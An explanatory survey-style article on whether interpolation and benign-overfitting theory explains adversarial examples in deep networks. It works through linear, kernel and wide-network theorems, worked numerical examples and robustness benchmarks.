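# Does interpolation theory explain adversarial examples in deep networks?

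## What are adversarial examples, and what would it mean for interpolation to explain them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated distance, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though the right answer has not changed. Usually the input is a photograph. An attacker shifts its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had named the object correctly now names something else, often with high confidence. A model interpolates when it fits every one of its training examples exactly, including mislabelled or noisy ones. Deep networks commonly do this and predict well on new inputs, but fail under attack. For linear models and kernel methods (which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity), mathematicians have proved that fitting noise exactly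 can make a model easy to fool even when its error on new, unaltered inputs stays low. It is an open question how far those proofs carry over to deep networks.

### Measuring an attack

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The l-infinity norm measures a perturbation by the largest change to any single number. The l2 norm measures its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 attack-resistant classifiers, uses the customary CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. The l-infinity limit, about 0.031, lets each number change by up to eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for colour. Changing every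 number by that much moves the image an l2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the l2 limit. A perturbation at the l2 limit, spread evenly, changes each number by a little over two steps.

Standard risk is a model's expected error on fresh inputs. Adversarial risk is its expected error when an attacker can first move each input by up to a fixed distance. For classifiers, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, write these as P[f(x) ≠ y] and P[some z within distance γ of x has f(z) ≠ y]. Suppose a classifier gets 6 of 100 unaltered test images wrong and an attacker can make it misclassify 40 more. Its standard risk is 0.06 and its adversarial risk is 0.46. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it gets right under every allowed perturbation, is 54%. Nobody can search every allowed perturbation, so researchers run strong attack programs and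 count the images the model still gets right. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

The main defence is adversarial training, which replaces the training inputs with perturbed ones that maximize the model's loss. It chooses weights θ to minimize the average of max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over training inputs x with labels y, where L is the loss and δ is any allowed perturbation. Given a photograph of a horse, an inner loop slightly changes the pixels to make the network's output as wrong as it can, and an outer step adjusts the weights so that the network still classifies the image as a horse. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to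 Adversarial Attacks* (2017) showed that using several gradient steps in the inner loop gives real resistance to attacks of the same kind.

### Two puzzles

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and they found one for every image they tried. They got AlexNet, a photo classifier, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise many times larger made the digits hardly readable, but half of them were still classified correctly. A network that generalizes well should not have errors so close to nearly every input. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors might be very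 rare but close to nearly every input, much as the rational numbers take up no length on the number line but lie close to every point on it.

The other puzzle came from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained with the same settings as before. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted all 50,000 random labels but scored 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and scored about 86% on the test images. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the network fitted those as well, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Textbooks attribute good prediction to models being too simple to memorize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's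 razor* (2026) explains that this account fails here because a model from a simple class should have been unable to fit the random labels.

Such a network is overparameterized, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so many settings fit the data exactly. In the smallest case, a linear model has two weights and one training example, and must output 2 on the input (1, 1). Any weights that sum to 2 fit this example, including (1, 1) and (101, −99). The minimum-norm interpolator is the solution with the smallest weights, here (1, 1), and gradient descent reaches this solution when the weights start at zero. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) starts from this standard fact. Both solutions fit perfectly, but the second is much more sensitive to changes in the input. If an attacker may shift each input by 0.01, the output of the first model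 moves by at most 0.02 and that of the second by at most 2.

A model can interpolate noisy data and still have close to the lowest possible test error. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) named this benign overfitting and worked out when it occurs for the minimum-norm interpolator. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) illustrates the effect with a triangle whose corners are training examples, two correctly labeled 0 and one mislabeled 1. The classifier interpolates the labels linearly across the triangle and predicts 1 wherever the result exceeds one half, so it is wrong on a quarter of the area. In d dimensions the share is 1/2^d, which is under a thousandth for ten dimensions. The mislabeled example therefore adds little to the average error, but an attacker who starts near it needs only a small change to the input to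 cause an error.

### What an explanation has to account for

The perturbations are very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's answer on a photograph of a panda by moving each value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They argued that small changes add up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. More recent measurements in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) are consistent with this. Raising image resolution from 64 to 400 cut the average squared change per pixel about fifteenfold on one image set, though the paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, real data or the networks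 themselves.

Adversarial examples also transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and made perturbations against a network trained on one half. At their original size, these perturbations fooled a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise. When enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, they fooled it 43% of the time, compared with about 3% for noise. The enlarged perturbations fooled a network with different layer sizes but the same training half 98% of the time. The two halves share no training examples, so the transfer between them is hard to explain if adversarial examples come from memorized mistakes. But part of the fragility could still depend on which examples a network has fitted, since the rate dropped from 98% to 43% when the training half changed.

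A single perturbation can change a network's label for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used 10,000 photographs to build one pattern for each of six networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a 0-to-255 scale. They then added the patterns to 50,000 other photographs. Each pattern changed its network's label for 78% to 94% of them, depending on the network. The pattern built for VGG-19 also changed more than half the labels on each of the other five networks. If adversarial examples came from small pockets of error around individual bad training points, like the corner of the triangle, it isn't obvious why one direction would lead into those pockets from most photographs.

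Adversarial training helps but does not solve the problem. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy and classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Part of that limit comes from the benchmark. In their small human study, about one in ten attacked images no longer fitted its original label, so it was not an adversarial example by the definition above.

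### Do robust classifiers exist?

People mostly still classify the perturbed images correctly, which suggests that a robust classifier is possible. However, the classes may lie too close together in pixel space for any classifier to be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by finding, for each image in four data sets, the nearest training image of a different class in l-infinity distance.

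| Data set | Usual attack radius | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Robustness requires images of different classes to be at least two attack radii apart. All four datasets meet this condition once Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels (in SVHN, three of 73,257 training images). In CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by 54 or more colour steps in at least one pixel, while the attacker can change each pixel by at most eight.

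They also proved that such a gap makes an accurate and robust classifier possible. Suppose the classes lie at least 2r apart, and assign each input to the nearest class. An image starts at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a move shorter than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so its classification doesn't change. Standard networks can represent a classifier close to this one. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's test images, solely to show that suitable weights exist, and it classified 100.00% of those images correctly and 99.99% under attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture scored 93.81% and 0.00%.

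Tens of thousands of images are a sparse sample of a 3,072-dimensional space, so wide gaps between them are partly to be expected. Yang and colleagues caution that their result does not guarantee robustness on the whole distribution. The nearest-class rule also requires knowing the full extent of each class, which no training set supplies. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any training-set size, there are problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy. The sceptic's reply still fails for these benchmarks, but that does not settle whether 50,000 images are enough to learn a robust classifier.

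### Three claims about the cause

"Interpolation explains adversarial examples" can mean three things, and the evidence for each differs. The three claims are compatible with one another and with causes outside interpolation. *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey that argues for the link, describes it as plausible that several mathematical effects combine to produce adversarial examples. One rival account attributes them to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on natural data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

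**The noise claim**, which has the strongest theorems, is that fitting mislabelled or noisy examples causes fragility. Belkin and colleagues consider an interpolating classifier whose error approaches the best possible as data accumulate. They show that if every region of input space has some label noise, the probability of a misclassified input shrinks towards zero, yet every input eventually has a misclassified one within any chosen distance, much as Szegedy and colleagues had guessed. This theorem describes a limit, however. Its proof needs a mislabelled training example near every input, and the number of examples this takes grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a benignly overfitted minimum-norm linear model is fragile even when the true function is robust.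 If the noise claim explains most of the fragility of deep networks, then cleaning the labels, or not fitting the bad ones, should remove most of that fragility. Sanyal and colleagues argue that label noise is one cause, but do not think it is the only one.

The stronger **exact-fit claim** is that driving training error to zero causes fragility even when every label is right. This is not always true, since the nearest-class rule fits separated data exactly and is robust. Classifiers can also be fragile without fitting their training data exactly. Szegedy and colleagues' linear digit classifier had 6.7% training error and misclassified images after changes of 0.062 per pixel, about the same as for their networks with zero training error (0.058 and 0.065). Exact fitting could still make fragility likely when data or parameters are limited.

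**The selection claim** is that many solutions fit the data, some of them robust, and the training method picks a fragile one. Sanyal and colleagues give a noise-free example. Put one class in small discs around the grid points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the other around (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. A slanted line separates the classes perfectly, but over a long run of discs no such line can stay more than about 0.35 from every centre. A chessboard rule, which labels each input by its nearest grid point, also separates them perfectly and keeps its boundary 0.5 from the centres. A learner restricted to straight lines is therefore more fragile on the same clean data. Their theorem guarantees only that the adversarial error is at least 0.0005, so it shows that the effect exists but gives little indication of its size.

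In deep networks, gradient descent selects the solution through its implicit bias, a tendency to reach certain solutions that the training objective does not specify. The linear results do not directly support the claim that this selection causes adversarial examples. Among linear models that fit the same data, the minimum-norm one is the least sensitive to l2 perturbations, but Hao and Zhang find that it is still fragile, so in their setting the noise causes the fragility. If selection is the cause in deep networks, interpolation is only the setting in which the harm occurs, and a different training method could fit the same data exactly and produce a robust network.

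## Why can a linear model that fits noise predict well and still be fragile?

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that even a model this simple can be fragile without overfitting. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of the digits wrong. Then they shifted every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the error rate rose to 99%. No change of up to 0.25 per pixel does more damage to a linear model. Random shifts of the same size do far less damage because their effects on the sum mostly cancel.

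A predictor can have this weakness without any training. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, consider m weak features, each equal to the target divided by √m, plus independent noise of similar size. Putting a weight of 1/√m on every feature averages out the noise and leaves a squared error of 1/m. With 10,000 features the error is 0.0001, but shifting every feature by 0.01 moves the output by 1, the target's standard deviation. This predictor was not fitted to any training data, so it does not interpolate, and its fragility does not support any of the three claims about interpolation. The example does depend on scale, since a shift of 0.01 is about 0.7 of each feature's standard deviation.

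### The weight norm sets the damage

Hao and Zhang limit the attack by its l2 length α and score a fitted model by its squared distance from the true linear function. Write θ for the true weights, θ̂ for the fitted ones and e for the model's error on an unaltered input. A perturbation δ adds δ·θ̂ to the output. For a perturbation of length α this is largest when δ points along θ̂, and it then equals α‖θ̂‖, where ‖θ̂‖ is the weight norm. The attacker picks whichever sign makes the existing error worse, so the squared error becomes

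(|e| + α‖θ̂‖)² = e² + 2α‖θ̂‖|e| + α²‖θ̂‖².

The middle term is never negative and never larger than the other two together. Averaging over inputs therefore gives

standard risk + α²‖θ̂‖² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2 × (standard risk + α²‖θ̂‖²).

So if a linear model predicts well, the l2 norm of its weights determines how fragile it is, to within a factor of two. Ribeiro and Schön prove the same bounds for other attacks. For l-infinity attacks, the sum of the weights' absolute values replaces the l2 norm.

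The most damaging direction is also the same for every input, up to its sign. A fixed perturbation changes every output by the same amount, which explains why universal perturbations exist in linear models.

### How a model absorbs noise without predicting badly

In one example, each of 1,000 training points has one signal feature of variance 1 and a million "tail" features of variance 0.000001 each. The label is the signal feature plus noise of variance 0.1, and the tail features carry no information about the label.

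Each training point's million tail values form a vector with a squared length of about 1. The dot product of two different points' tails is about 0.001, so the tails are almost perpendicular. Suppose noise raises one label by 0.3. The minimum-norm interpolator fits this noise by adding about 0.3 times that point's tail to the weights. This raises the output by about 0.3 on that point and changes it by about 0.0003 on any other.

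The model makes an addition like this for each of the 1,000 points. Because the tails are nearly perpendicular, the squared lengths of the additions sum to about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. Fitting the noise therefore raises the squared weight norm from about 1 to about 101.

This hardly changes the prediction on a new input. The input's tail is nearly perpendicular to everything the model has added, so the extra squared error is about 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001. The noise also slightly disturbs the weight on the signal feature, which adds another 0.0001. The total is 0.0002, on top of the unavoidable 0.1. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the extra error from noise generally has this form. Up to constant factors, it is σ²(k/n + n/R), where σ² is the noise variance, n the number of training points, k the number of high-variance directions and R the effective number of tail directions.

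An attacker who knows the weights can shift the input in their direction. By the lower bound, an attack of length 0.1 adds at least about 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the squared error, which is as bad as always predicting zero. The attack shifts a typical tail feature by only about 0.0001, a tenth of its standard deviation. A random perturbation of the same length would move the output by about 0.001 instead of 1.

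### Hao and Zhang's theorem

Hao and Zhang turn this into a theorem about what happens as n grows. They sort the directions of the input space by variance. The tail starts where the total remaining variance, T, first reaches a constant times n times the largest single variance that remains. They assume that the true function is linear with finite weights, and that the inputs are mixtures of independent components without heavy tails. Four conditions make the overfitting benign:

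- The number of directions before the tail is a vanishing fraction of n.
- The effective number of tail directions grows faster than n.
- The part of the true function that lies in the tail contributes vanishing variance.
- T/n is small enough that the tail does not noticeably shrink the weights on the signal.

The ratio of σ² to T/n must also grow without limit. Under these conditions, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to zero, while its adversarial risk divided by α² tends to infinity for every attack length α above zero.

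The main step of the proof is that noise adds at least a constant times nσ²/T to the squared weight norm. In the worked example this ratio is 1,000 × 0.1 / 1 = 100. Benign overfitting needs T to be small compared with n, because otherwise the tail features keep the model from recovering much of the signal, but a small T also makes the weights large. If each of the million tail features had variance 1, as the signal feature does, the noise would add only about 0.0001 to the squared norm, but the model would be useless because it would recover only about a thousandth of the signal.

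More data makes the fragility worse. With 10,000 training points and the original features, the noise adds about 1,000 to the squared norm but still adds only about 0.001 to the test error.

This strongly supports the noise claim, at least in linear models. It doesn't support the selection claim, since no other linear fit has a smaller norm, but a nonlinear exact fit might still do better. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, consider nonlinear fits too. They prove that, for smooth true functions on a cube of fixed dimension, every method that fits noisy labels exactly has a worst-case adversarial risk above the best achievable. The extra term is roughly the largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach, averaged over inputs.

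However, their mechanism is local and weakens quickly as the dimension rises. In ten dimensions, an l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 fills about a ten-millionth of the unit cube. With 1,000 evenly spread training points, only about one test input in ten thousand has a training point within that radius. In the linear example, the attacker doesn't need to come near any training point, because each bit of fitted noise has changed the weights the model applies to every input.

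There are good reasons to be careful about extending the linear theorem. Shamir (*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, 2022) shows that when the true function is not linear, the minimum-norm interpolator generally converges to the wrong predictor, so in regression the overfitting is usually not benign to begin with. Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (*Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, 2021) object that an attacker who can perturb the input in more directions than there are training points is unreasonably powerful. Hao and Zhang prove a version of the theorem for very wide networks whose weights barely change in training, but Hou, Peng and Yang (*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, 2026) say its assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

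The theorem also fits poorly with what Szegedy and colleagues found about transfer. Suppose two models learn from separate sets of 1,000 points in the worked example. Their noise-fitted weights are almost perpendicular, so an attack that moves the first model's output by 1 moves the second's by only about 0.01. Fitted noise could help to explain why fewer attacks transferred between models trained on different halves of the data, but not why some still did.

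### Cleaning the labels or refusing to fit them

If fitted noise causes the fragility, removing the noise from the labels should help. So should ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ‖θ̂‖² to the average squared training error so that the model no longer fits the data exactly. Both remedies work in the example. The table below uses a true signal weight of 1 and λ = 0.01, and its last column gives the lower bound α²‖θ̂‖².

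| Model | Squared weight norm | Squared error without attack | Added by an attack of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Interpolator, noisy labels | about 101 | 0.0002 | about 1 |
| Interpolator, clean labels | about 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Ridge regression, noisy labels | about 1.8 | 0.0002 | about 0.02 |

Ridge regression leaves about ten elevenths of the label noise unfitted and loses essentially no accuracy. This is possible only because the signal sits in a single feature, and deleting the tail features would have worked as well. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that deleting the tail can give both accuracy and robustness when the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, but they argue that in practice nobody knows where the cutoff should be.

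Hao and Zhang's second theorem deals with harder cases, in which the variances and the true weights both fall off slowly and the noise is not large enough to overwhelm the signal. For every choice of λ, either the adversarial risk diverges or the ratio of the standard risk to the interpolator's goes to infinity. They say this shows that the two risks cannot both be small. That is stronger than what they prove, because the interpolator's standard risk is itself going to zero. A ridge model can stay robust while its standard risk also goes to zero. The theorem implies only that this risk falls more slowly than the interpolator's, which may or may not matter for a given application.

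Adversarial training does not always help either. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that, up to a certain attack radius, adversarial training finds the minimum-norm interpolator. In the worked example, with Gaussian noise, that radius is about 0.01, so training against weaker attacks returns the same fragile weights.

Fitting noise can be less harmful in classification, though the amount of noise matters a great deal. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy data and still come close to the lowest possible standard and adversarial risk, provided the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang reconcile this with their own result by noting that Chen, Cao and Gu's result requires a low noise level.

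### Does exact fitting do harm when there is no noise?

Hao and Zhang remark that without noise the minimum-norm interpolator is always robust. Its weights are then the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs. A projection cannot be longer than the original vector, so the interpolator's weight norm is at most that of the true function. They conclude that overfitting noise causes the fragility.

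Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) seem to contradict this in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. Their inputs have d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, with the ratio of d to n held fixed as both grow, and their labels have no noise. The attacker can move an input only at right angles to the true weights, so the correct answer never changes. They derive an exact formula for the risk under attack and find that ridge regression has lower risk than the interpolator.

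Standard risk counts two kinds of error equally, but an attacker can exploit only one of them. The fitted weights can fall short along the true direction (parallel error), and they can include weight at right angles to it (orthogonal error). Standard risk is the sum of the two squared errors. The attacker can exploit only the orthogonal error, so under an attack of length ε the coefficient on its square rises from 1 to 1 + ε², and the risk gains a further term that grows with the orthogonal error. Starting from an exact fit, a small ridge penalty lowers the squared orthogonal error by almost as much as it raises the squared parallel error, so the standard risk barely changes while the risk under attack falls.

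With two features per training point, true weights of norm 1 and ε = 0.4, the formula gives the interpolator a parallel squared error of 0.25, an orthogonal squared error of 0.25 and a risk under attack of 0.77. Setting λ to 0.25 raises the parallel part to 0.35 and lowers the orthogonal part to 0.18. The standard risk rises from 0.50 to 0.52, while the risk under attack falls only slightly, to 0.75. With eight features per training point, the interpolator's risk under attack is 1.09, which is worse than the 1.00 of a model that always outputs zero. The best ridge model in this case learns almost nothing, and its risk under attack is barely below 1.00.

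Both results can hold because they concern different questions. Hao and Zhang ask whether adversarial risk diverges, and in Donhauser and colleagues' noiseless setting it does not, because the weight norm cannot exceed 1. Donhauser and colleagues ask whether the interpolator is the best choice under attack, and it isn't. Calling noiseless interpolation "always robust" is therefore too generous, though nothing in this regression setting resembles the hundredfold effect of noise in the worked example.

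Donhauser and colleagues give the exact-fit claim some support, including in their classification experiments. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on clean, high-dimensional data and again found that regularized models had lower risk under attack than exact fits. They then flipped some of the training labels. Once enough labels were wrong, the unregularized classifier could no longer fit the data exactly, and its risk under attack fell. Label noise helped in that experiment by preventing a harmful exact fit. They don't recommend adding noise, since a well-chosen ridge penalty did better. They also found that shallow networks trained on a cleaned set of handwritten 1s and 3s were more robust when training stopped early.

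The projection argument is also limited because it bounds how strongly the output responds to changes in the features that the weights multiply, but an attacker usually changes the raw input from which a model computes those features. Narang and colleagues study a model whose input is a single number and whose features are many sine and cosine waves of that number. In their simplest example, the training points are evenly spaced and every label is +1, with no noise. A constant function fits these labels exactly and is perfectly robust. Many fast waves also equal 1 at every training point, and spreading the weight over K equally scaled waves reduces the squared norm to 1/K of what one wave would need. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore puts a large share of its weight on fast waves. Its output reaches 1 at each training point, dips below zero right beside it, and stays barely above zero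 almost everywhere else.

The sign of this output is correct for almost every input, but an attacker can reach a dip by moving the input a distance of order 1/n. Narang and colleagues prove that these models' classification error goes to 0 as n grows, while their error under attack can go to 1. This supports the selection claim. A robust exact fit exists within the same family of models, but minimizing the weight norm produces a fragile one.

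## Do the kernel results describe real neural networks?

In Narang and colleagues' example, the features are fixed in advance, and training only sets the weight on each. An ordinary neural network also changes its features during training, so theorems about linear models do not automatically apply to it. The theorems can apply approximately to a network so wide that its features hardly change, because such a network behaves like kernel regression.

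### Kernel regression

A kernel k(x, x′) scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + … + cₙk(x, xₙ).

A kernel method predicts with a function f, which is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training inputs. To interpolate, it chooses the weights c so that f matches every training label. It does this by solving Kc = y, where K is the table of similarities between training inputs and y is the list of labels. The solution is the kernel version of the minimum-norm interpolator. For example, suppose two training inputs have similarity 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, and their labels are 1 and 0. The weights are then 4/3 and −2/3, so a new input with similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.4 to the second gets the prediction (4/3)(0.8) − (2/3)(0.4) = 0.8.

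Gradient descent reaches the same function gradually if it starts from zero, and it fits some patterns in the labels faster than others. These patterns are the eigenvectors of K. With very small steps, the model has fitted a share 1 − e^(−λt/n) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ after training time t. In the example, the pattern "both labels equal" has eigenvalue 1.5 and the pattern "labels opposite" has eigenvalue 0.5. When t/n reaches 2, the model has fitted 95% of the equal pattern and 63% of the opposite one. Noise that sets one input apart from its neighbours tends to lie in patterns with small eigenvalues, so stopping early can leave much of it unfitted.

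### From a wide network to a kernel

Write ∇f(x) for the derivatives of a network's output on x with respect to its weights. A gradient step on a training input x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′). To first order, this changes the output on x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

This dot product is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how far training on one input shifts the prediction on another. If the NTK stays constant during training, training the network on squared error is the same as kernel regression by gradient descent.

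K stays nearly constant during training when the network is very wide. Suppose a layer has m neurons and the network divides their sum by √m, so that the output has a derivative of about 1/√m with respect to each weight. If every weight moves by 1/√m in the direction that helps fit a label, each changes the output by about 1/m, and the m changes add up to about 1, which is enough to fit the label. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by only about 0.01 from a starting value of about 1, so the derivatives, and therefore K, hardly change. This is called the lazy regime, as opposed to the feature-learning regime, in which the weights move far enough to change K.

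*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) studies a two-layer network whose kernel has a simple formula. Only the first layer is trained. Its neurons are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. A neuron is active when its input is positive, and it contributes to K(x, x′) only if it is active on both x and x′. K(x, x′) is therefore x·x′ times the share of neurons active on both. For random starting weights, that share is 1/2 − θ/2π, where θ is the angle between x and x′, so it is a half when they point in the same direction and a quarter when they are perpendicular.

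The theoretical guarantee is weak at realistic widths. Hou and colleagues rely on a bound on the gap between the network and the kernel that shrinks like m^(−1/12)√(ln m) as the layer width m grows. Widening every layer from ten thousand neurons to a trillion would cut this bound by less than a factor of three, though the true gap may be much smaller than the bound.

### Hao and Zhang's theorem for wide networks

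Hao and Zhang extend their linear theorem to a two-layer ReLU network in the lazy regime and reach the same conclusion. They replace the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights. They assume that the true function has this form, with weights close to the starting ones, and that the label noise has constant variance. The input dimension must grow faster than the number of training examples, and the width faster than the square of the input dimension.

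The formulas support the objection by Hou and colleagues that the assumptions about the true function make this effectively a linear model. The high input dimension points the same way. Under Hao and Zhang's conditions, almost any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, so about a quarter of the neurons are active on both and K(x, x′) is close to x·x′/4. A kernel proportional to the dot product is just linear regression. (Hao and Zhang also train the output layer, which adds roughly a constant and another multiple of the dot product.)

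Their lower bound on adversarial risk also resembles the one for linear models. Up to a constant, it is α²σ²nT/l², where l is the total variance of the inputs and T is the part in the tail. When nearly all the variance lies in the tail, as in their own example, the bound becomes α²σ²n/T, the same expression as in the linear case. The theorem therefore adds little evidence about nonlinear networks. It also applies poorly to CIFAR-10, which has far more training images than numbers per image.

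### Interpolating with narrow spikes

If the dimension stays fixed while the data grow, ordinary wide ReLU networks do not overfit benignly. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model using the standard ReLU kernels keeps an excess test error of at least a constant times the noise variance, however much data it gets. This holds even without an exact fit, once training error is a fixed fraction below the noise level. The function has to bend towards each noisy label, but the kernel limits how sharply it can bend, so it is wrong over a region of volume about 1/n around many of the n training points. Together, these regions fill a constant share of the space.

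Their remedy is to let the function bend more sharply. They add a small and very narrow kernel to a smooth one:

k = k_smooth + ρ k_spike.

The spike kernel equals 1 when two inputs coincide and is almost zero between different training points. On the training inputs it therefore adds ρ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix K, and the coefficients solve (K_smooth + ρI)c = y, the same equation as ridge regression with the smooth kernel. Away from the training points the spikes vanish, so the model predicts what ridge regression would. At training point i the spike adds ρcᵢ, which is the gap between the label and the ridge prediction. Haas and colleagues prove that, with suitable ρ and spike width, test error tends to the best possible in any fixed dimension, even though the model fits every noisy label.

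Adding a small, fast wave to each ReLU gives a wide network the same shape, a smooth function plus spikes. The wave is about 0.014 sin(100z + π/4), where z is the neuron's input. It hardly changes the neuron's output, but its slope reaches 1.4, and the NTK depends on slopes. In an experiment with 20,000 hidden neurons and 15 noisy training points on a circle, the plain ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the network with the wave fitted all 15 points and kept its test error close to optimal. Putting the learned weights into a plain ReLU network removed the spikes and left the smooth part. This is a proof of concept, and it is unclear how to get the same effect with more complex networks and data.

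### The spikes under attack

Hou and colleagues work out what an attacker can do to such models. Their adversarial risk compares the output on the moved input with the true value at the original input. For l2 attacks of radius r in d dimensions, they prove that the best achievable risk is of order

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

where s is the smoothness of the true function, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The term in r is there because the true function itself changes within the attacker's reach. The other term is the usual cost of learning from n noisy examples.

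When s is above d/2, a wide network in the lazy regime achieves this rate if training stops at about time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). The stopping time doesn't depend on the attack radius, so up to constant factors the same stopping time works for standard risk and for attacks of any radius. But it depends on s, which is usually unknown in practice.

If training continues to an exact fit, the adversarial risk grows at least in proportion to log(nr^d). This result requires nr^d, roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach, to grow without limit. The spiky model has the same lower bound even though its standard risk goes to zero. Hou and colleagues describe its adversarial risk as infinite, but they prove only this logarithmic lower bound.

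Suppose 1,000 training points are spread evenly over a unit square and the attack radius is 0.05. In their version of the spiky model, the spikes are about 0.00003 wide. Discs of that radius around the training points cover about three millionths of the square, so the spikes hardly affect test error. But a typical input has about eight training points within reach, and an attacker can move it onto the one with the most noise, typically about 1.7 standard deviations. With 100,000 points, about 785 are within reach and the largest noise is typically about 3.3 standard deviations, so the squared error rises from about 3 to about 11 times the noise variance.

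The proof for the exact fit uses only that the function passes through the noisy labels, so it would also hold for a feature-learning network that fits them exactly. The results about training time do need the kernel, and they leave a large gap between the best stopping time and the times covered by the overfitting theorem. For two-dimensional inputs and a true function with s = 1.5, the best stopping time is about n^0.6, while the theorem covers only times beyond n⁴. With 1,000 points, these are about 63 and a trillion.

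Experiments partly fill this gap. Hou and colleagues computed the kernel's predictions over training time on synthetic data in one and five dimensions and on diabetes data with ten inputs. Adversarial risk fell and then rose in all three cases, but it rose drastically only in one dimension and levelled off in the other two.

Peng and Yang trained an ordinary network, with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes over the data, its median test error rose from 0.595 to 0.681, and its error under an attack of 0.1 per input rose from 1.313 to 3.042. With all the predictors included (seven dimensions by their count), the damage was smaller. That fits the theory, since if 300 training cars were spread evenly, on average about 12 would be within the attacker's reach in two dimensions and about 0.004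 in seven.

Attacks on image classifiers cannot work by moving a test image onto a training image with another label, because the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes are too wide. Peng and Yang therefore overstate their result when they conclude that overparameterized networks that interpolate are fundamentally incapable of robustness. Under their own theorem, the adversarial risk of the best interpolating method still tends to zero if the attack radius shrinks faster than the spacing between training points, n^(−1/d).

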